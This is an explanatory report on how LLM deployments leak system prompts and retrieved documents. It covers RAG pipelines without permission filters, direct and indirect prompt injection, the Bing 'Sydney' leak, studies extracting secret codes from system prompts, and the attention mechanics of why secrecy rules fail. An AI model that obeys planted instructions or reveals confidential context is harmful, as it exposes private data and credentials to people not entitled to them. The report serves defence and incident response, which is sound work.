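# Data disclosure from language model deployments without a software exploit: system prompts and retrieved documents

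## What the model reads and who receives its answers

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies use these models to run customer chatbots, search assistants and internal help desks. A deployment is one of these products in use, with its own instructions and often its own store of documents. Data disclosure occurs when a deployment's answers reveal confidential text to someone not entitled to see it. This can happen without any attack on the software, because some of the text the product is built to use in its answers is confidential.

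This report covers text that the product gives the model when it answers. Models can also reproduce fragments of their training data, but that problem arises earlier and has other remedies. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places data poisoning mainly in training and prompt leaking in deployment, and lists document retrieval as a further source of risk.

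The simplest deployments have no tools. The model cannot send an email, query a database or open a web page, and its only output is text on a screen. That limits what can go wrong, but the model can still disclose its system prompt or retrieved documents in its answer.

### How one answer comes about

The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules. The user types a message. In many products the application also fetches passages from a document store. Before the model runs, the application joins all of this and any earlier turns of the conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context. The hidden context is the part that the user's screen does not show, usually the system prompt and the fetched passages.

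The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection* (2023), reduced the simplest kind of application to one line of code, which runs the model on the developer's instructions plus the user's input and returns the result. Retrieval adds text to the input but doesn't change the rest of the design.

From the context the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If $s$ is the system prompt, $c_1, \dots, c_k$ the fetched passages, $u$ the user's message and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer, then

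$$p(y \mid s, c_1, \dots, c_k, u) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid s, c_1, \dots, c_k, u, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Every factor is conditioned on every passage, so a confidential sentence in $c_3$ can influence each word of the answer, and the model can copy the sentence in full. The formula has no term for the person who will read $y$. A developer can write that person's name and rank into the system prompt, but they are then part of the text in $s$, and how they affect the answer depends on the model's training.

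### How retrieval picks the passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual name for fetching passages and adding them to the context. It lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data, such as last month's travel policy. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

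To index the documents in advance, a program cleans them and splits them into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar vectors for passages on similar subjects. The vectors go into a database built for fast comparison. Because each file is split, a confidentiality notice on its first page usually ends up only in the first chunk.

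Retrieval starts when the user asks something. The system turns the question into a vector $q$ with the same embedding model and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The system keeps the $k$ chunks with the highest scores. For generation, it inserts those chunks into the context beside a prepared prompt, and the model writes its answer.

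The similarity score measures only how closely a chunk matches the query in subject. It does not depend on who is asking or whether the chunk comes from a public brochure or a restricted file. The basic pipeline does not check permissions, though a developer can add a permission filter outside the model that admits only chunks the current user may read.

Bodea and colleagues distinguish leakage, where the pipeline exposes data in normal operation, from adversarial manipulation, where someone deliberately tries to misuse it. They also found that in many papers on leakage, the researchers do not specify which form they aim to prevent. This makes deployments harder to assess, because a protection at one point in the pipeline may do nothing at another.

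### Role labels without a barrier

The application uses special tokens to label each stretch of text as system, user, model or retrieved material. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as one continuous stream in which the labels are supposed to set an order of priority: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use retrieved text as information without following instructions in it. Developers train models to follow this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy. But the labels are "conventions, not architectural separation", as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) puts it.

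Other software can separate instructions from data. A well-written database application sends its command and the user's input through separate channels, so nothing a customer types into a name field can run as a command. Processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable. But a standard language model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a retrieved memo, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*. The model has to learn in training to infer from the surrounding text which of the two it is reading.

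Ye and colleagues measured how well that inference works. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Only the labels differed, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that its output depended almost entirely on the style of the text. On average, it rated the model's reasoning passages 85% likely to be reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text.

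Evidence from activations alone would not prove much about leaks, because activations are not behaviour. The same researchers also examined 1,000 attempts to make agents (models with tools) send data out. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Serpa and colleagues tested plain chat models by placing a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 of them, with orders never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to print the code, and it succeeded with 296. Of the other 67, the researchers had discarded 17 and had not finished testing 50, so the study does not show that any model is safe. It also does not measure how often ordinary users would succeed, because one success in a persistent campaign was enough to count. The study does show that the priority of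 system instructions over user instructions failed at least once in most of the models on a large commercial marketplace.

The standard design lacks this barrier, but the design can be changed. Zverev and colleagues built a variant in which an instruction token keeps its usual embedding $E_x$, while the same token in a data passage gets a rotated one, $R E_x$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation. The model can then distinguish the two from its first layer onward. In models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the change raised a standard score for separating instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points. On one benchmark of instructions planted in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%.

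Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. In Zverev and colleagues' scheme, a model should *execute* instructions and *process* data, and processing means turning the data into output. A model that followed no instructions in a retrieved salary letter could still summarise the letter faithfully for whoever asked.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection takes advantage of the missing barrier. In direct prompt injection, a user's own message makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, instructions in a document that the model reads have the same effect. The two types differ in how the text reaches the model, so an injection that the user typed is direct, however elaborately it is disguised.

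In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside found that a plain sentence in the user's input could override the task a developer had set for OpenAI's GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, Willison then named the weakness, and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of the writing assistant Notion AI. Willison had noticed that the method could make an application print its own prompt, and he expected carefully written prompts to become valuable intellectual property.

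The first systematic test followed that November, when Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tried two attacks on GPT-3 using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking, which makes the model print a text of the attacker's choice, worked in up to 58.6% of cases. Prompt leaking, which makes it print the developer's instructions, worked in up to 23.6%. Small changes in phrasing greatly affected the results, and the least effective request for the prompt worked 2.9% of the time. The most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to hijack, at 58.6% against 13.8% for the smallest. These models predate instruction-hierarchy training, which researchers formalised in 2024, so the figures do not represent current rates, but the division into hijacking and leaking has held up better.

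Prompt leaking reached the press in February 2023, days after Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a first group of users. Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023) reported that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to recite a list of internal rules in which it went by the name Sydney. In one refusal to disclose its internal alias, the chatbot stated the alias. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, soon extracted a list of rules too, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*.

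At first outsiders could not be sure that the rules were real, because Business Insider failed to reproduce Liu's result and models can invent plausible documents. Microsoft later confirmed that the list was genuine, as BGR's *Bing’s secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) recounted. The last rule required the chatbot to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The leak did not depend on Bing's ability to search the web, because the rules the chatbot revealed in its answer were already in its context.

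In all these cases, the person who typed the message also wanted the text. Greshake and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption the same month in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so an outsider who never touches the chat window can plant instructions where the system is likely to fetch them. They demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot and on their own applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer Bing's chatbot even when the person viewing the page couldn't see that text. They also warned that models that read only private files or documentation are at risk, since somebody writes those too. A company assistant that never looks at the internet is therefore exposed to everyone who can save a file in its document store.

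### A staff assistant with 12,000 chunks

In an invented example, a company of 400 employees runs an assistant that answers questions about its policies and procedures. The assistant has no tools. Its document store holds 12,000 chunks, of which 11,700 are open to all staff. The other 300 come from personnel files that only six people may read. They are in the store because the indexing program ran under an account that could open every folder. Any employee can add a page to the company wiki, and the program indexes new pages overnight. The system retrieves the five closest chunks for each question ($k = 5$) and does not filter them by the employee's permissions.

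An employee who is not one of the six asks whether parental leave can be split into two blocks. The context for that question might contain the following.

| Item in the context | Who wrote it | Who is entitled to read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the assistant's role, tone and rules | The developers | The developers |
| The question | The employee | The employee |
| Chunk 1: parental leave policy | Personnel department | All 400 staff |
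| Chunk 2: how to apply for leave | Personnel department | All 400 staff |
| Chunk 3: pay during leave | Payroll | All 400 staff |
| Chunk 4: wiki page with tips on planning leave | Another employee | All 400 staff |
| Chunk 5: note that a named colleague split their leave after a hospital stay | Personnel department | Six people |

The system retrieved the fifth chunk because it matches the employee's question well, perhaps better than the policy does. A helpful answer might well cite this chunk as a precedent.

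Personnel chunks make up 2.5% of the store. If the system drew its five chunks at random, about 12% of contexts would contain at least one of them ($1 - 0.975^5 \approx 0.12$). Real retrieval depends on the question. A question about the printer will almost never retrieve a personnel file, while questions about leave, pay, sickness or discipline will do so far more than 12% of the time, because personnel files cover those subjects. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

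In the simplest set-up, the answer appears only on the screen of the employee who asked. Many products add an outward channel, which is any route by which all or part of an answer reaches someone else, such as a conversation that staff can share by link or a transcript that a support contractor reads. Whether a leak counts as a disclosure depends on who is entitled to the text. The table shows who is entitled to each item, except perhaps the system prompt, which some companies would be willing to publish.

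Confidential text can leave this assistant by three routes. First, an employee's message can cause the model to include all or part of the system prompt in its answer. Second, even without an injection, a sincere question about leave can retrieve a personnel chunk, which the model then summarises for one of the 394 people who are not allowed to read it. Third, a wiki page can contain an instruction that makes the model repeat other parts of its context. This exposes that text to the person asking or, if there is an outward channel, to the page's author.

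## Deciding whether a leak is a disclosure and what follows

Data can leave the staff assistant by any of the three routes without a programming error. A security team that looks for a broken component may therefore find nothing and close the case, even though someone in another department now knows about a colleague's hospital stay.

### Disclosure when every component works

Confidentiality concerns who receives information. A clerk who mails a salary letter to the wrong address has disclosed the salary, even though the printer and the postal service worked correctly. A conventional vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that makes software depart from its specification and that a developer can find and patch. Intruders often reach data through such flaws, so disclosures and vulnerabilities tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other.

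In the parental leave example, every component met its specification, but the wrong person received the text. The retriever returned the five chunks closest to the question, as designed. The model was designed to write a helpful answer from its context, and including a precedent made the answer more helpful. The application then displayed the answer to the person who asked.

Let $A(x)$ be the people entitled to read an item $x$, and $R$ the people who receive the answer. A disclosure occurs when the answer conveys confidential content from $x$ to someone who is in $R$ but not in $A(x)$. Neither code nor intent appears in this definition. It also yields a condition under which an answer cannot disclose the system prompt or any retrieved passage, whatever the model writes:

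$$R \subseteq A(s) \cap A(c_1) \cap \dots \cap A(c_k).$$

The condition requires that everyone who receives the answer be entitled to the whole hidden context. In the leave example, only six people are entitled to see the personnel note, and the employee is not one of them, so the condition fails. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the model might have answered from the policy and ignored the note. But then only the model's choice of words would have prevented a disclosure.

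If only the developers are allowed to read the system prompt $s$, no answer to an ordinary user meets the condition. Much of the dispute about prompt leaks is over whether a company should allow users to see the prompt or rely on the model never to repeat it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

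The staff assistant is in a similar position. It answers whoever asks, using text collected by an indexing account with access to every folder.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applied the idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He was arguing against a comparison that many security professionals make. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this completely by keeping commands and input in separate channels. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a language model gives developers no equivalent place to enforce the separation. Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer instructions and marking which text is data all add the distinction on top of a technology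 that lacks it.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a program like Hardy's compiler, for instance by making each request carry the user's authority. With a language model, he argues, they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, so the technology may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This judgement applies to current models, and the redesign by Zverev and colleagues shows that the architecture can improve, though a substantial share of attacks still worked.

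His most serious warnings concern models that call tools, where the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with those tools directly. An assistant without tools can only write text, so the damage depends on what is in its context and who reads its answers. He quotes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that suits this case well. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the context includes a wiki page that any employee could have written, the assistant should have access only to what any employee may read. The rule keeps the wiki page and the personnel note out of the same context, even if the model cannot recognise a planted instruction.

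### Whether this is only missing authorisation

An experienced engineer might object that little of this is new. A file server that gives personnel files to all staff lacks an authorisation check, and it hardly matters whether a language model paraphrases the files before staff read them.

For the leave question, the objection is right. The indexing account could open every folder, and the retriever did not check the employee's permissions. An auditor can locate both faults and a developer can correct them. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has an entry for missing permission checks, CWE-862 (Missing Authorization). If the company's specification for the assistant included its rule about personnel files, the leak would count as a conventional vulnerability. The components pass their tests because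 nobody wrote that rule into any component's specification.

The objection applies less well to the system prompt. An authorisation check decides whether a party may read an item, but the model has to read the system prompt to work. A check on the answer would have to judge whether it conveys the prompt's meaning, perhaps in paraphrase or in another language, which a list of permissions cannot determine.

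A planted instruction can also get past a permission filter that works correctly. Suppose one of the six people entitled to personnel files asks about a leave case and shares the conversation by link with a project group. The system retrieves a personnel chunk and a wiki page containing a planted instruction, and the filter admits both because the person asking may read them. The instruction makes the answer include more of the personnel chunk than the question called for, and the wiki page's author can read it through the shared link.

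The application could open a shared link to an answer only for people entitled to every chunk behind that answer. This check would work, but it would also block many harmless answers, because the application cannot easily tell which chunks influenced an answer. Authorisation outside the model is the right remedy for most of these leaks. However, a reviewer who checks only whether the person asking was entitled to each chunk will miss the shared link, and read permissions cannot keep a system prompt from the model, which has to read it.

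### Where the fault lies in four cases

A user may obtain a system prompt that contains only the assistant's role, tone and some rules. If the company would be willing to publish it, there is no disclosure and no fault. If the company considers the wording valuable, the user has received something they were not entitled to, but the company chose to put that wording into the context of every conversation. Hiding the rules also has limited benefit, because attackers can work out many of them by using the application and watching how it responds, as OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* points out. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose lists of leading risks many developers use as a checklist.

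A leak is more serious when the prompt contains credentials. An API key is a string that gives a program access to another service, and anyone who has it can often use that service from anywhere until somebody revokes the key. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a mapping service. The developer is at fault for putting a key in the prompt, and also for relying on the prompt alone to enforce a rule. OWASP's example is a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If no other system checks that limit, the bank has a problem even if nobody ever reads the prompt.

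When retrieval has no permission check, the fault is in the pipeline. There is no attacker, and the employee who asked about leave did nothing wrong. The context usually doesn't record who may read each chunk, so even a more capable or obedient model would have no sound basis for leaving the note out.

A planted instruction involves an attacker, but the design fault is that the system combined text anyone could write with text only a few people are allowed to read, then sent the result through an outbound channel. If the untrusted text, the restricted text or the outbound channel had been missing, the confidential text would not have reached the page's author.

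| Case | Where the fault lies | Nearest CWE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without secrets | No security fault, unless some control depends on hiding the prompt | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, if the owner has reason to treat the text as sensitive |
| Prompt holding credentials | The developer's decision to put them there | CWE-798, hard-coded credentials |
| Retrieval without a permission check | The indexing account and the missing filter | CWE-862, missing authorization |
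| Planted instruction | Untrusted and confidential text in one context, with an outward channel | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting; CWE-441, the confused deputy |

CWE-200 could describe the outcome in every row. MITRE discourages analysts from using it to label a flaw because it describes a consequence, loss of confidentiality, without identifying the cause. If an incident report gives only CWE-200, readers can tell that the wrong person received something, but not what to repair.

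### What OWASP and the vendors call it

In its 2025 entry, OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. In the notation above, this means assuming that $A(s)$ is everyone. OWASP sees the real risk as a password stored in the prompt, or an application that leaves authorisation to the model, rather than the leak of the wording. The advice is sound because an application that follows it stays safe when the model fails. It is less useful to a company whose prompt is its product, since following it means no longer counting on the prompt staying secret.

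OWASP published its next list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It replaces System Prompt Leakage, seventh in the previous list, with Hidden Context Exposure, which ranks eighth. The new category also covers developer instructions, policy information and the descriptions of tools that an application gives the model, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP. The advice, which is much the same as before, is that developers should assume users can discover all of this material, keep secrets out of it and never make it the sole control over access.

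*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security-training company SecureFlag, counts retrieved policy and knowledge-base text as hidden context. It rates the impact of exposure from informational, when the context has no secrets or security logic, to critical, when it contains credentials or when authorisation depends on its secrecy. That range fits the four cases better than any single rating. But the advice to treat hidden context as discoverable cannot be applied to retrieved documents in the same way, because a company can remove a password from a prompt without losing anything, while the six people who handle personnel files may need the assistant to read those files.

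A leaked personnel note would also fall under sensitive information disclosure, which OWASP ranks second. Infosecurity Magazine reported that practitioners' ranking of this risk closely matches the record of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first but would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the counts. The counts are still a reason to check ordinary access rights at least as carefully as defences against attackers.

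Microsoft applied a narrower test to reports from the engineer John Russell around the start of 2026. According to TecnetOne, an IT security company, Russell reported four issues in the Copilot assistant, including direct and indirect injections that exposed the system prompt, a way around file upload restrictions, and a way to run commands in Copilot's isolated environment. Microsoft replied that none of them crossed a defined security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and the user gained no unauthorised data or higher privileges. Russell answered that other assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude, refused the same inputs, so the cause must be weak validation by Microsoft rather than a limit of the technology.

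Microsoft's best argument is that a boundary test directs repair work to the cases where one person can harm another. A user who reads Copilot's general instructions has not obtained anyone else's documents. Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have made these inputs fail, but weaker evidence that any vendor can keep a prompt hidden, since Serpa and colleagues got a secret code out of most of the models they tested by persisting.

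Microsoft's bounty rules, which set out what it pays outside researchers to find, follow the same reasoning. In February and March 2026, Microsoft offered participants in a hacking event up to $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, including up to $8,000 for critical information disclosure. It typically paid nothing for attempts to leak the system prompt or for injections with no security impact on users other than the attacker. Another Microsoft bounty page lists supposed prompt leaks as a kind of hallucination, since a model can invent a convincing prompt. Microsoft has treated Copilot leaks as vulnerabilities where one person could harm another. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes one example, a chain of flaws that Microsoft patched under a CVE number (an identifier in the public register of vulnerabilities).

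The event's rules also excluded most problems caused by a customer's configuration, and flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. If the staff assistant had been built on Copilot, the exposure of the personnel files would probably have earned no award, although it is the most harmful of the ordinary leaks described here. An operator can learn from a bounty decision whether the vendor considers the fault its own to fix, but not whether the employee was entitled to the note.

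Two Chinese platforms, Alibaba and Baidu, took prompt leaks more seriously. When Yang and colleagues reported leaks to six companies that host applications, these two classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave some bounty acknowledgments, while the other four acknowledged the reports but assigned no formal severity. The best argument for a medium rating is that some of the leaked prompts contained working credentials, and that these platforms host other developers' prompts, so a leak exposes a customer's work to strangers. Microsoft, by contrast, was mostly judging the exposure of its own instructions.

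Under OpenAI's public policy, as quoted by Yang and colleagues, model safety issues do not fit well in a bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is reasonable for a bounty, which pays for one finding and expects one repair, but whether an issue can be directly fixed is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The four cases also show the policy's limits, because a developer can directly fix a password in a prompt or a missing permission filter, even if problems in the model can't be fixed.

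### What the law asks

Whether a leak is a breach under data protection law does not depend on how a bug bounty programme classifies it. Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The regulation's security duties, in Articles 5 and 32, cover organisational as well as technical measures, so a breach of security does not require an intruder or a software flaw. Sending a letter or email to the wrong person is a familiar example. If an assistant tells an employee about a colleague's hospital stay, the disclosure fits the definition even if every component worked. Leaking a system prompt that contains no personal data is not a personal data breach, however valuable the prompt may be.

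Under Article 33, the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the supervisory authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A controller that needs longer to investigate can send the information in stages. If an outside supplier processes the data, it must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report.

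If the risk to individuals is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so operators should check which version is in force.

Whether trade-secret law protects leaked information depends partly on what the owner did before the leak. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the US statute requires that a trade secret derive economic value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Both conditions are hard to apply to a system prompt. Rutledge (2025) asks whether details can still be a trade secret if a model freely provides them, and how allegedly improper access affects the requirement of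 reasonable efforts.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider to get past the limits on non-medical use, then making dozens of prompt injection attempts to learn how the product worked. The complaint included claims of trade secret misappropriation, computer fraud and breach of contract. Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged that anyone had misappropriated one, and that the federal computer fraud statute does not apply to public websites.

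The court never decided the matter. In August 2025, Doximity, a medical network company that OpenEvidence was suing separately, announced that it had acquired Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October but kept the right to sue again, and it planned to pursue its allegations in another of its cases (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). That autumn it also agreed to settle a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity have now settled too (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 20 October 2026).

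Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, conclude that the Pathway case raised but did not answer the questions about reasonable measures and ready ascertainability. They note that courts usually protect hidden architecture far more than anything visible in a user interface. A leaked prompt is hard to classify because it is hidden text that reaches the user through the interface. A defendant could cite OWASP's guidance and argue that an owner who ignored a well-known warning did not take reasonable measures. The owner could answer that the law does not require perfect measures, and could point to a login, terms of use and an instruction to the model to keep the prompt private. Until a court decides, contract may be the safer basis for a claim. The law firm Steptoe advises AI developers to put strong protections in their terms of use, alongside technical access controls.

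### After a confirmed leak

The operator should first confirm that the text is real, because models can invent both prompts and personnel notes. Unlike the outsiders in the Sydney case, the operator has the originals and can compare the text with them. The operator should also save the logs and a copy of the index before repairing the system. The index changes every night, and without the old version the company may be unable to reconstruct which chunks a question retrieved.

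The operator needs to immediately revoke any credential in the leaked text at the service that issued it and create a new one. Deleting the credential from the prompt is not enough, because other people may already have copies. The service's records may show whether a stranger used the old credential. The new one should be stored where the model cannot read it.

The operator next needs to establish who received which chunks. David C suggests that operators log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. A useful record of each answer includes the user, the time, the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, the complete answer and anyone who later opened it through a shared link. These logs contain the same confidential text as the leak, so access to them should be at least as restricted as access to the source documents.

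Suppose that the staff assistant in the invented example answered 9,000 questions in 90 days, and that 540 contexts included a personnel chunk. The six entitled people asked 40 of those questions, so reviewers read the other 500 answers. They find that 70 conveyed something confidential, to 62 employees, about 45 of their colleagues. The company could not have ruled out any of the 500 if it had logged only the chunk identifiers. If it had logged only the answers, reviewers would have had to recognise personnel information, some of it paraphrased, among all 9,000. Reviewers also need to read whole conversations, because a detail from one answer stays in the context and can reappear in a later answer.

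The company can stop further leaks of this kind by removing the 300 personnel chunks from the index, or by taking the assistant offline, until a permission filter works. The indexing account should lose access to folders it does not need. Staff also have to find the copies the leak created, such as saved conversations, shared links and transcripts held by a support contractor. If a planted instruction caused the leak, they also have to remove the page that contains it, and the page's edit history may show who wrote it. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model not to discuss personnel matters does not fix the access problem, because the model would still receive the notes.

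The company should decide whether to give notice while this work is under way. The 72 hours probably start when it is reasonably certain that one employee received one colleague's data, so it should not wait for the full count. The recipients are colleagues with duties of confidentiality, which lowers the risk somewhat. But they may know the people concerned, and a hospital stay is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The company would struggle to argue that the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, so it should plan to notify the authority and consider telling the 45 colleagues. If only a prompt without personal data had leaked, the GDPR would not require notice, though a contract with a customer or supplier might.

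## How system prompts are revealed

Many developers try to protect a system prompt by adding a sentence that forbids the model to reveal it. With this instruction, the model often refuses a casual request for the prompt but still reveals it when asked indirectly.

System prompts can be revealed partly because the model has to read them, and training has made it good at copying, translating and summarising whatever it reads. Companies want those skills so that an assistant can, for example, quote a travel policy when answering a question about it, but the skills work just as well on the system prompt.

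The secrecy rule can also conflict with the user's request. Instruction-hierarchy training makes the model follow the rule more often, provided it detects the conflict. This is easy when a user asks for the system prompt by name, but Yang and colleagues point out that many leak requests contain no override attempt and look like ordinary requests to go back over earlier text.

Most companies would not want a model that never mentioned its instructions. For example, a staff assistant's prompt might forbid it to discuss individual employees. Someone who asks why it won't say when a colleague is back should get an explanation, and any honest explanation reveals the rule. The model therefore has to judge in each conversation how much of its prompt it may disclose, and a flat ban on disclosure does little to help it decide.

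### Copied, paraphrased and inferred prompts

A system prompt can leak through paraphrase or in pieces. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts a reconstruction as leakage if it is verbatim, nearly verbatim or equivalent in meaning, whether it comes from one answer or is pieced together from several.

Suppose the staff assistant's prompt includes a rule to send every question about a grievance to an outside law firm. In a verbatim leak, the model prints that rule word for word. In a paraphrased leak, it tells the employee in different words, or in Spanish, that grievances go to outside lawyers. An employee could also infer the rule by asking a dozen ordinary questions about grievances and noticing that every answer ends with the same firm's telephone number. Yang and colleagues call this prompt stealing and distinguish it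 from leaking because the model never repeats its instructions.

Verbatim copying, paraphrase and inference expose different things. A user can infer a rule because it changes how the assistant behaves. A password in the prompt usually can't be inferred, since the answers would be the same with a different password, and it is useful to an attacker only if copied exactly. Some forms are also easier for an operator to detect than others. A program that compares each answer with the prompt's wording will find a verbatim copy but may miss a good paraphrase, and it can't detect a user inferring a rule from answers that are individually harmless.

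### How the request outweighs the rule

Yang and colleagues looked inside three open models to find out why secrecy rules fail. They examined attention, the part of the calculation that gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes when the model produces the next one. The weights add up to 1.

For each model the researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy rules and 200 leak requests, which made 200,000 test cases. They counted an attack as successful if the model explicitly revealed the prompt and as failed if it clearly refused. Then they compared the attention on the secrecy rule with the attention on the request, using what they call the defence attention ratio:

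$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention that the answer's tokens place on a token of the secrecy rule, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average they place on a token of the request. A ratio of 0.5 means the rule and the request get equal attention per token. In all three models, successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones. The researchers call this shift towards the request attention drift.

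The ratio was already low at the first token of the answer, before the model had copied anything. A low ratio over the whole answer would be weak evidence on its own, because the model may attend less to the rule against copying once it has started to copy its prompt.

They next traced where the difference arises. The calculation has four stages:

1. The model represents each token $i$ in the context as a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_i$. At this stage the rule and the request hardly differ in magnitude.
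2. It converts each hidden state into a key, $k_i = W_K h_i$, where $W_K$ is a table of numbers fixed in training. A small difference in favour of the request appears.
3. It compares each key with a query vector $q$, which represents what the model needs for the next token. The score is $\ell_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. The request now has a clear lead among the scores that are zero or higher, probably because an answer is usually closer in meaning to the question than to a standing rule.
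4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, $a_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. The gap widens sharply.

Softmax widens the gap because it is exponential. In an invented example, the rule and the request have 20 tokens each. Four of the rule's tokens score 2.0, five of the request's score 2.5, and the rest score −4. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$, $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$, the rule's total is about 30 and the request's is about 61. The request gets twice the attention, though it has only one more high-scoring token and its high scores are only a quarter larger. The defence attention ratio is about 0.33.

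The averages that Yang and colleagues report imply a milder tilt. For texts of equal length, they approximate the ratio of attention on the request to attention on the rule as

$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_D} \, e^{\mu_A - \mu_D},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of tokens with a score of zero or more, $\mu$ is the average of those scores, and $A$ and $D$ stand for the request and the rule. In Mistral-7B, 8.7% of the request's tokens had such scores, averaging 0.62, against 5.8% of the rule's tokens, averaging 0.52. That gives the request about 1.6 times as much attention. For the two Llama models the figure is about 1.2, which corresponds to a defence attention ratio of 0.45.

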